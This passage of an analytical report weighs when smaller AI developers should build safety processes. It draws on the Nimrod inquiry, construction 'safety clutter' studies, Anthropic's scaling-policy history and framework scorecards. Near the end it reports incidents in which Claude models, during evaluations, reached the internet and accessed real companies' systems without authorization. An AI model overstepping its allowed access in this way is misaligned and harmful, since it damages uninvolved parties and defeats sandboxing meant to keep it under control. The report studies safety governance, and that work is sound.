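Haddon-Cave attributed this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Once people believed that, they treated the safety case as paperwork to fill in. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but it didn't change the outcome.

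Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's priorities. The ministry was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years and kept reorganizing itself. A former senior officer told him that by 2004 people had to be on top of their budgets to get ahead, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness.

### A late process with the answer already decided

Nimrod is mainly evidence about safety paperwork that comes late, though it is often cited as a warning against safety paperwork in general. XV230 entered service in October 1969, and work on its safety case began more than 31 years later. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the work as "archaeological". The engineers gathered old design records to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid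 and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, that trying to reconstruct the safety case a system should have had during development does more harm than good.

A sub-frontier developer that waited to build safety processes until its models crossed a threshold could be in a similar position. Its product would already be on sale, and some of the people who chose the training data and safeguards would have left. Whoever wrote the safety case would be justifying decisions that the firm could no longer easily reverse. Kelly calls one version of this the "apologetic safety case", in which the developer avoids uncomfortable facts because they might require a redesign.

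British rules made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun. Whether the ministry started early therefore depends on what "required" means. It started before the law required it to, but three decades late given the actual risk.

The case for waiting depends on real hazards showing staff when a procedure isn't working. The Nimrod had plenty of real hazards, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard the leaks as normal because none had destroyed an aircraft. Hazards that rarely cause an accident may therefore lead people to underestimate the danger. Hazards could still expose a bad procedure in a factory, where it soon leads to an injury, but the catastrophes that worry AI researchers are more like the Nimrod fire.

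The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" resembles a developer's belief that its model is too weak to be dangerous. In both cases people reach their conclusion before the assessment, and each uneventful year seems to confirm it. The Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the permanent refueling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and the RAF had started using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. Similarly, a model's good record as a chat assistant is weak evidence of what it can do after a customer connects it to new tools or trains it further.

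Unlike the belief about the Nimrod, which was false for decades, a sub-frontier developer's belief about its model may well be true. The developer can also test the belief fairly easily by running the same evaluations on its own model and on a stronger one that others have released. It would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, since the belief may no longer be true.

This problem also affects firms that build safety processes early. If everyone at a firm knows that its model is weak, the evaluators also start with their conclusion, though it is probably right in this case. After three years of writing the same reassuring report, they might write it again about a model that is no longer weak. Starting early avoids having to reconstruct old decisions, but it doesn't prevent a team from assuming its conclusion.

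### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many were far too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. The cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants had never seen the aircraft they wrote about, and in a few firms secretaries had prepared the documents. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the safety argument was sound.

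The rail industry had the same problem. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash, a railway inspector testified that hiring consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors checked paperwork but not what happened in practice.

Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, which he called invaluable. He wanted the ministry to write them in-house, give front-line staff a major role, and rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He summed up his advice in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

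British regulators still use safety cases and also teach how they can fail. ONR, the country's nuclear regulator, includes the faults of the Nimrod safety case in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. *MASSC Issue 3*, the safety case manual from the military aviation regulator (MAA), has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case and Kelly's work.

Two of these remedies would be awkward for a small AI firm. "Home-grown" rules out the quickest route, copying a leading developer's framework or handing the work to outside evaluators. Haddon-Cave accepts that organizations sometimes have to outsource, but says they must not outsource their thinking. They need to remain an "intelligent customer", able to ask a contractor hard questions. A small firm could do this with one or two people who can read an evaluator's report and challenge its findings. The Nimrod accident also shows that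 in-house staff aren't enough by themselves, because the ministry's own team rated the fatal hazard tolerable.

Haddon-Cave's advice that safety cases be proportionate supports the argument for waiting. He complained that they often cost far more than the risks justified. A start-up with ten employees and a weak model would deserve the same criticism if it wrote a full safety case for each release. A two-page statement of what the model might do, how the firm checked and what remains unknown would be closer to his advice.

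The Nimrod's safety case also took four years, longer than the FAA gives charter operators to set up an entire safety management system, and it still didn't work. A firm can't assume a process works just because people have spent a long time on it.

### How clutter builds up

Fraud and negligence on the Nimrod's scale are unusual. A more common problem is safety clutter, meaning safety procedures, documents and roles that pile up without making operations safer. Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker described it in 2018. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarize the three mechanisms that they thought produce it:

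- **Duplication:** people do several similar activities that serve the same purpose.
- **Generalization:** a firm applies a rule outside the setting it was meant for, for example by making office staff follow the rules for dangerous fieldwork.
- **Over-specification:** a simple precaution turns into a long and detailed procedure.

All three mechanisms could occur at an AI firm. A developer might duplicate work by writing separate risk assessments for California, the European Union and its largest customer, or over-specify by requiring a 50-item checklist for every retrained version of a model. Generalization bears most directly on building early, because a firm that copies a leading developer's framework applies rules written for the strongest models to a model that can't do what those rules guard against.

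Rae and his coauthors also explained why clutter persists. Safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt people to add more, while almost nothing prompts them to review the old ones. Fear of blame makes the imbalance worse. A regulator told Lim, Lingard and colleagues, for *Decluttering Safety* (2025), that firms keep outdated policies because they could be held to account if they changed one and an accident followed.

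Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. One described statements of safe working methods that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Because nobody read them, firms had added a card covering the same hazards for workers to fill in before each task. One company could track its vehicles live but still required drivers to complete a journey form. A contractor counted nine audits in 20 days.

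These habits take time away from more useful work. A contractor told Lim and colleagues that in some weeks he spent about 70% of his time on administration and 30% looking at the site. Workers also become cynical, tick boxes without checking anything, and may believe they are safe because there are so many procedures.

Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher then spent about 200 hours observing crews on 11 building sites. Workers described a morning's paperwork that took more than an hour and a half, and three meetings that delayed the start of a job from 6:25 to 9:25. One person received about a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought managers only wanted the numbers.

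Their main conclusion is that clutter usually comes from how people carry out an activity, not from the activity itself. A briefing before a dangerous job can be valuable, but a third briefing on the same hazard is waste. Redesigning the activity can fix nine of their 11 types of clutter, such as repeated work or a report nobody uses. It can't fix the other two, in which the activity rests on a false assumption or no longer fits the work.

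Several workers also said that managers respond to a serious accident by adding requirements for everyone, without asking why the existing ones failed. This happens whether a firm starts early or late. A developer that built its first process in the weeks after a frightening incident would probably rush to add blanket rules. A firm that started early would have had longer to accumulate unnecessary rules, but also more calm periods to remove them.

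In the worked example, the money wasted on clutter wouldn't change the decision to start now. If nobody ever removed a procedure and costs grew by 20% a year, they would take more than seven years to quadruple, and starting now would be better even at four times the cost. Clutter matters more if it makes engineers so cynical that they ignore the evaluators, because nearly all the early work could then be useless and waiting would be better.

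### What inquiries and interviews can't show

Investigators hold inquiries after disasters, so they rarely examine organizations that had equally bad safety processes but no accident. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, though most of those aircraft were not destroyed in accidents. If 80% of safety cases were paperwork exercises and safety cases had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find a bad one in about 80% of crashes.

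The Nimrod inquiry is stronger evidence than that, because Haddon-Cave traced one hazard from the engineers' list to the fire. But he concluded with hindsight that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. He knew which hazard on the list had mattered, while the ministry's team had to pick it out beforehand. A careful team would also have had to persuade a cost-cutting ministry to modify or ground an aircraft it was using in war.

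Interviews have a different weakness, because they record what people believe about a procedure's usefulness. A welder knows how long a form takes, but he is poorly placed to judge whether it prevents an accident that happens on one site in a thousand, and he may never know if it did prevent one. Raheemy and colleagues say that they didn't measure safety outcomes and can't estimate how common each kind of clutter is.

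The choice of participants may matter too. The 29 experts belonged to the industry alliance that paid for the study. Large contractors such as Multiplex and Laing O'Rourke helped fund the Australian research, as did a regulator. Contractors would save money if they had fewer requirements to meet. But the union officials, who had no such interest, made many of the same complaints.

Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove the procedures people call clutter, so some of these procedures may do more good than workers think. They add that earlier research, including the 2018 paper that introduced the term, tended to rely on front-line workers or a single organization.

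Rae, Provan and colleagues argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) that safety researchers should study ordinary work more than accidents. For AI firms, this would mean observing evaluators and release meetings over several months, because published frameworks can't show whether anyone reads them. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had the same limitation.

### How to tell a working process from a paper one

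These studies suggest several checks an observer could make at an AI firm. The table pairs each check with a failure from the Nimrod, the railways or the building sites.

| Sign of a working process | The opposite, as it happened |
|---|---|
| The people who build and run the product know the safety assessment and helped to write it | Very few people at RAF Kinloss knew that the Nimrod had a safety case |
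| Each open hazard has an owner and a deadline, and can hold up approval | The MOD accepted work with 40% of the hazards open |
| The outside reviewer has read the work and sometimes disagrees | QinetiQ approved reports that its staff hadn't read |
| The assessors can say what result would change their conclusion | The Nimrod's assessors assumed it was "safe anyway" |
| Somebody uses the results to decide something | A building worker received more near-miss reports than anyone could read |
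| The firm has recently dropped or replaced a procedure | A company kept its journey form after it began tracking vehicles live |
| Auditors test the safeguards themselves | Rail auditors followed paper trails |

The clearest sign that a firm follows its safety process in practice would be a release that it delayed or changed because of its evaluators' findings. A sub-frontier developer may not have one for years, because its models may give it no reason to delay, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the process exists only on paper. An observer could also look for signs that don't depend on having a dangerous model, by asking an engineer outside the safety team where to find the latest assessment, or asking the safety team which test it last abandoned and why.

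MOD guidance on safety cases now has a section on what to do if the case concludes that a system isn't safe enough. An AI firm whose framework has no equivalent has probably not thought seriously about getting that result.

Firms could fake most of these signs once they knew that outsiders were looking for them. A manager can delete an old form every December or invite an engineer to sign the assessment. Finding a hidden ability planted in a test model, as suggested earlier, is harder to fake, provided that someone outside the team plants it. If evaluators who made only a token effort had a one-in-five chance of noticing each hidden ability, they would find at least four out of five less than 1% of the time. An observer could therefore learn a good deal from five such tests.

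The exercise should continue until someone decides whether to release the model. BAE Systems' engineers found Hazard H73 and listed it, but then nobody assessed it properly and the ministry's team called it tolerable.

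## What AI developers report from building safeguards early

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case of an AI firm that wrote safety rules before its models needed them. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, activated the stronger safeguards it called for in May 2025, and rewrote the policy in February 2026. The record is long enough to compare what the company planned with what it later kept. However, Anthropic wrote most of that record itself, and it had far more money and staff than a sub-frontier developer has.

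### From policy to working safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the next level up once a model reached a given ability. Anthropic already had ASL-2 in place. ASL-3 added protection against theft of the model's weights and against people of modest means who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's rewrite, says it deliberately left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

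After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its safety policy. The review, published with the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), lists several lapses. Anthropic finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for the models it had in 2024.

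Anthropic's first year with its safety process went as those who favor building early would expect. A new team made beginners' mistakes when mistakes could do little harm, and the company began to track the gaps in its tests. But that year also gives some support to those who favor waiting. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing, so after a year it lengthened the interval to six months.

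In October 2024 Anthropic also published its plans for ASL-3. It intended to screen requests and answers in real time, check conversations again afterward, and vet customers who needed exemptions. It listed 17 kinds of security control, from buying laptops directly from approved manufacturers to planting fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. Many of these controls were already in place. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

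That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3. Among the threats the standard had to protect against, the old version left out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new version left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model with its safeguards defeated, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak spreading online than from theft by one of a few employees. The reasoning may be sound, but relaxing the standard in the month Anthropic claimed to meet it invites suspicion.

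### What a public goal achieved

Holden Karnofsky gives the most detailed account from inside Anthropic. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined the company full-time in January 2025. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that he also led the rewrite. He is defending his own decision, so his list of the old policy's faults calls for some caution, though he takes the blame for several of them.

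Karnofsky counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's main defense against them is a set of classifiers, smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have reached its current level of resistance without something very like the policy.

The policy put pressure on researchers to develop the classifiers, but Karnofsky gives more weight to how it coordinated everyone else. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and views of what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's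 support gave them a reason to cooperate, and the designated Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

A sub-frontier developer that copied Anthropic's framework would still have to do this coordination itself. But a firm with 50 employees has fewer departments to coordinate, so this part of the work could go faster.

Documenting safeguards also helped. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its staff wrote a report for the board and the public explaining why the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky says gathering the material showed them their weaknesses. People who later wanted to loosen a safeguard were often told they would have to explain the change in the next update.

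Karnofsky is unsure whether resisting jailbreaks on this one subject deserved so much of the company's energy. More than nine months after ASL-3 began, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk without ASL-3 was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. In the simple model's terms, the firm knew roughly what it had spent but had no estimate of *D*, the loss from being unready.

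Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. It led the company to hire and build more in security, which he thinks was good, but it also concentrated effort on protecting the model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that they drew attention away from dull, general security work that protects against many threats at once.

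In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That fits Karnofsky's worry but doesn't prove it, because a firm could report a number like that after neglecting security or after simply starting to search much harder. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that AI tools are finding problems on this scale across the industry.

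### Goals that nobody could reach

The policy worked worst for the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic had barely defined them, but people generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such security in time without pausing development, possibly for years. RAND's researchers had already said that their highest security level was not currently possible.

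According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

He also describes a less obvious drawback of the old policy, under which declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have obliged the company to stop. This created enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The Nimrod's assessors assumed the aircraft was safe, whereas Anthropic's own safety policy gave its assessors a strong incentive to find its models safe.

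That pressure had more influence because test results were ambiguous. Anthropic found its thresholds far less clear than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends.

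The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced both parts with a single threshold in February 2026, and revised the wording in April and July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects of future models. In a document dated a day earlier, Anthropic says its newest released model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain."

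The company with perhaps the most practice at these tests couldn't tell when it had crossed its own thresholds, but it acted as a precaution. A sub-frontier developer that plans to monitor its models and wait for a clear test result before building the rest of its process may never get that result. It would do better to treat the leading developers' precautions as its signal to build.

Correcting the policy was also slow. Karnofsky began to push for the changes in February 2025, and they took effect a year later. He says the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. The simple model left out this entrenchment. Here it caused a year of distorted planning, a real loss but a much smaller one than the theory of imprinting might suggest. Much of the delay came about because people treated the policy as a solemn promise that the company could not honorably weaken. A firm that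 had kept its distant plans out of its public commitments could have changed those plans sooner.

Karnofsky concludes from this experience that a public safety goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial if reaching it would still look worthwhile after circumstances changed. He compares setting an unreachable goal to trying to break the world record in a five-kilometer run, when the runner would go faster by trying to beat a personal best. Jailbreak resistance was ambitious and achievable. Security against state-backed thieves was not achievable, and Karnofsky isn't certain that protecting the weights was the best use of effort even where it was achievable.

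The revised policy applies this rule through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It has turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

### Which parts lasted

The rewrite gives some evidence on *q*, the share of early work that proves useful later. The table shows what happened to parts of the earlier policy.

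| Part of the process | Before the rewrite | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer responsible for the policy | In place from the first version | Kept, with wider duties |
| A channel for staff to report breaches | In place | Kept and expanded |
| Filters for chemical and biological weapons | Active from May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Testing schedule | Every three months | Lengthened to six months in 2024 |
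| Tests that the board approved in advance | In the first version | Dropped in 2024 |
| Threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided | Triggered ASL-3 | Became a prompt for more tests in 2024 |
| Safeguards for much stronger models | Mostly undefined | Became recommendations to the industry |
| Promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready | In place, with an escape clause | Dropped, except in a few situations |

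The company kept people with authority and safeguards against a danger it understood, but discarded specific tests, numerical margins and plans for distant models. This matches the earlier guess that *q* is high for authority and low for particular tests, though one company's choices aren't enough to establish it. Some of the discarded work was still useful, since evaluators learned from tests they later abandoned.

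Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its reason was not that the promise was useless against the danger.

### What the critics say

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the fullest case against the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He approves of Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but says the company broke promises that people had relied on, including when deciding whether to support it or work there. He quotes an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who concedes that much of what the company and its staff said in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more binding than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment.

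Mowshowitz also thinks the new goals will achieve less, because a company that must stop when its safeguards fall short has a strong reason to build them, while one that only looks bad when it misses a goal can choose to accept that. Chris Painter of METR liked the public reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that raises an alarm.

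Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy but came to see it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let it lower its safeguards if rivals failed to match them. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep, and they note that the rewrite didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. They still worry that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

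Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree about what made ASL-3 happen. Mowshowitz credits the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky says the old policy never led people to sacrifice everything else for safety, and that it worked because everyone knew the goal was public and the leadership wanted it. If Karnofsky is right, a roadmap can do the same job. The history of ASL-3 doesn't show who is right, because the company had both the public goal and the threat at the time.

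Early results under the roadmap slightly favor Karnofsky. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. It aimed to do this by January 2027 but had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, about 12 weeks early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings. But Anthropic judged its own result, and another goal it reported meeting by April only required it to launch some research projects.

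Anthropic has also held back when no rule plainly required it to. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This voluntary restraint is welcome, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, because a binding promise matters most when managers would rather not keep it. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz still calls the company's standard "woefully inadequate".

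Karnofsky's remarks about less committed companies may be the most relevant to a sub-frontier developer. He thinks a firm that makes a promise only to look good will hardly change its behavior, and will abandon the promise once it becomes expensive. Safety policies depend on some people inside the firm taking them seriously. This is another case of decoupling, and it suggests hiring one or two such people before publishing a framework.

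### How late a follower would be

Anthropic took about 20 months from publishing its policy to activating ASL-3. A sub-frontier developer that waits for a leader to cross a threshold has less time than that. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months, and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

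Suppose a developer is four months behind the leader, needs 20 months to build its safeguards, and starts when the leader crosses a threshold. Its own model crosses the threshold four months later, 16 months before the safeguards are ready. If the developer is six to 12 months behind, the safeguards are eight to 14 months late.

The 20 months may overstate the lead time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 only when its tests could no longer rule out the danger, so the safeguards might have been ready earlier if the company had needed them. Counting from the detailed plans of October 2024 gives seven months, but that is probably too short for a firm starting with nothing, because Anthropic already had evaluators, researchers working on filters and many of the security controls.

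The difference matters a lot. The table applies the worked example's invented costs to both lead times. The warning is the time between the leader's crossing and the follower's.

| Lead time | Warning | Average cost of starting now | Average cost of waiting for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 4 months | $63 million | $178 million |
| 20 months | 12 months | $63 million | $112 million |
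| 7 months | 4 months | $34 million | $48 million |
| 7 months | 12 months | $34 million | $24 million |

If a follower can build its safeguards in seven months, waiting for the leader becomes cheaper once the follower has about six months' warning. That is the best numerical case for waiting so far, and it is realistic for a Chinese developer at the usual distance behind the American leaders. It fails for a firm four months behind, and it fails at either distance if the safeguards take closer to 20 months to build.

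The calculation also assumes that the follower learns of the crossing on the day it happens. Leaders use some of their models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed. The follower is therefore likely to get less warning than the gap between the models suggests.

### Why a follower might be quicker

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and he counts on this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since built similar filters for biological weapons. A developer starting today can read about the layered design that Anthropic settled on, skip the designs it discarded, and avoid mistakes such as the three-month schedule.

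But a framework is a document, while the filters are software that a firm has to build into its product and keep updating. Both companies that produced their frameworks within months were also already among the leaders. The filters protect only models that a firm runs on its own computers, so open-weight developers can't adopt the part of ASL-3 that worked best.

Outside evaluators could save a follower time too. In the autumn of 2026, METR published an independent review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company gave METR's researchers internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let them interview staff. Anthropic redacted much of the report, which a co-founder admitted makes it harder for others to check. The company has also started working with evaluators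 who have nearly the same access as employees.

These arrangements are new and serve a company that can afford to host them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) says there are no well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing risk reports in full. If few evaluators can do this work and leading developers want their time, a small developer may have to wait. METR began the review months before it published, so a firm can't count on hiring outsiders at short notice.

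Outside review seems to involve real disagreement, which is one sign of a working process. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

Comparable accounts by smaller developers are hard to find, so we can only guess how quickly a company behind the leading developers builds safeguards. Anthropic recommends that anyone who decides which developers must justify their models' safety try to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily. This recommendation would be easier to apply if a few smaller developers published what their safeguards cost and how long they took to build.

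A follower that delays building a safety process can also weaken the leaders' safeguards. Anthropic still promises to hold back a model in some situations, including when every competitor with a similarly powerful model, or one on the way, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them. With even one fast follower that had no safety process, this condition would not be met. Karnofsky also thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

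### When a test causes the harm

Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, during evaluations, reached the internet and accessed real companies' systems without authorization. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the incidents should be seen as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence that the models had harmful goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz's summary of a critic's complaints. Misconfiguration may therefore be only part of the explanation.

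Nearly three years after Anthropic published the industry's first safety framework, one of the company's tests damaged the interests of uninvolved people. The only reliable way to learn whether a model can break into computers is to let it try, so evaluators have to isolate it from real ones, which is known as sandboxing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers sandboxing in both training and evaluations.

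A firm that pays an outside company to run such tests still has to know whether the test environment can contain the model, because the firm owns the model and will have to explain any escape. Haddon-Cave's idea of the "intelligent customer" applies here too, but a customer who can't judge the contractor's work may now cause an accident as well as fail to spot one.

The incidents also point to a risk in the earlier suggestion that evaluators practice on stronger models from other developers. A sub-frontier developer's own model might do little harm if a test reached outside systems, but a stronger borrowed model could do more, and the evaluators would be beginners. Question-and-answer tests and exercises with planted abilities carry much less of this risk, because evaluators can run them on a computer with no network connection. Live hacking tests should wait until the firm has a security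 engineer who can check, before each run, what the model could reach.

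## Scorecards of AI developers' safety frameworks

Small developers have published very little about how they built their safeguards, but several have published safety frameworks, which outside groups grade. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on each of its criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, grades nine companies twice a year on a wider range of evidence. Neither scorecard was designed to compare companies that built safety processes early with those that built them late, but together they show which parts of a safety process sub-frontier developers have put in writing.

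### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues carried out SaferAI's study. They took risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance and turned them into 65 criteria in four areas, which count equally:

- **Risk identification:** listing the dangers, looking for new ones and working out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis:** deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds that keep the firm below that level.
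- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards against misuse and protection against loss of control.
- **Governance:** who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a passing reference, 25% for sparse detail, and up to 100% for an exemplary provision. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can point to any sentence it thinks they misread.

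The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion.

The 54% is probably slightly too high, because a score that the graders set too generously is more likely to be the highest of the twelve and so count toward the total. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24% and supplied several of the top scores, as the researchers disclose. Even so, 54% is strong evidence that the typical firm could have written a much fuller framework using only what its rivals had already published.

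### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere

The table shows the four firms' scores alongside the median for all twelve and the score for combining the best provisions.

| Area | Amazon | Cohere | Microsoft | xAI | Median of the twelve | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 7% | 7% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis | 16% | 5% | 13% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
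| Risk treatment | 23% | 12% | 28% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 21% | 7% | 25% | 16% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 8% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 54% |

Amazon earned the highest security score of any company, 74%, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. But it didn't specify which safeguards against misuse apply at which level of ability, and its framework gives internal auditors no role. Microsoft scored 49% for security and did better on governance. It was the only company to clearly name senior executives as owners of particular risks, and it had the top score for internal audit, though that was only 50%.

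Microsoft lost the most points on risk identification. Like most of the twelve companies, it didn't explain why it excluded some risks or how it would find new ones. Its score seems to be based on the framework it had before the February 2026 rewrite.

xAI was better at describing dangers than at preventing them. It set out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which no other company had done. It also put a number on the misuse it most wants to prevent: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But on security it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which scored 0%. It scored 10% on how it decides whether to release a model, and 0% on reporting risks to senior management.

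xAI had also weakened its framework between February and August 2025. The earlier draft promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, and the later version dropped the promise. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite having promised to share its evaluation results. That is decoupling of the plainest kind. xAI has replaced the August version twice since then, so its 16% describes a policy that is no longer in force.

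Cohere came last. Its framework excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models, saying that research on those risks is immature. It scored 0% for how it tests models for dangerous abilities and 10% for how it decides whether to release a model. But Cohere had the clearest method of any company for prioritizing risks, because it rates each harm by likelihood and severity.

Someone who favors waiting could fairly call Cohere's framework proportionate, since it focuses on harms that Cohere's customers could soon face. Stelling and colleagues apply the same 65 criteria to every company, regardless of what its models can do, so a sensible small framework and a negligent one could both score 8%.

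### Governance has the most to copy

The medians for the four areas are all between 16% and 21%, but the best provisions range from 39% for risk analysis to 75% for governance. The gap between the median and the best is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest for risk analysis, at 22.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI firms can improve their governance by adopting existing practices, but that risk analysis needs new methods. Firms can copy the risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had for decades. Nobody has yet worked out how to state an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe, or how to show that a set of safeguards keeps the risk below it. No company scored above 10% for defining the risk it accepts in terms of both probability and severity, or for setting a numerical target for its safeguards,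 such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

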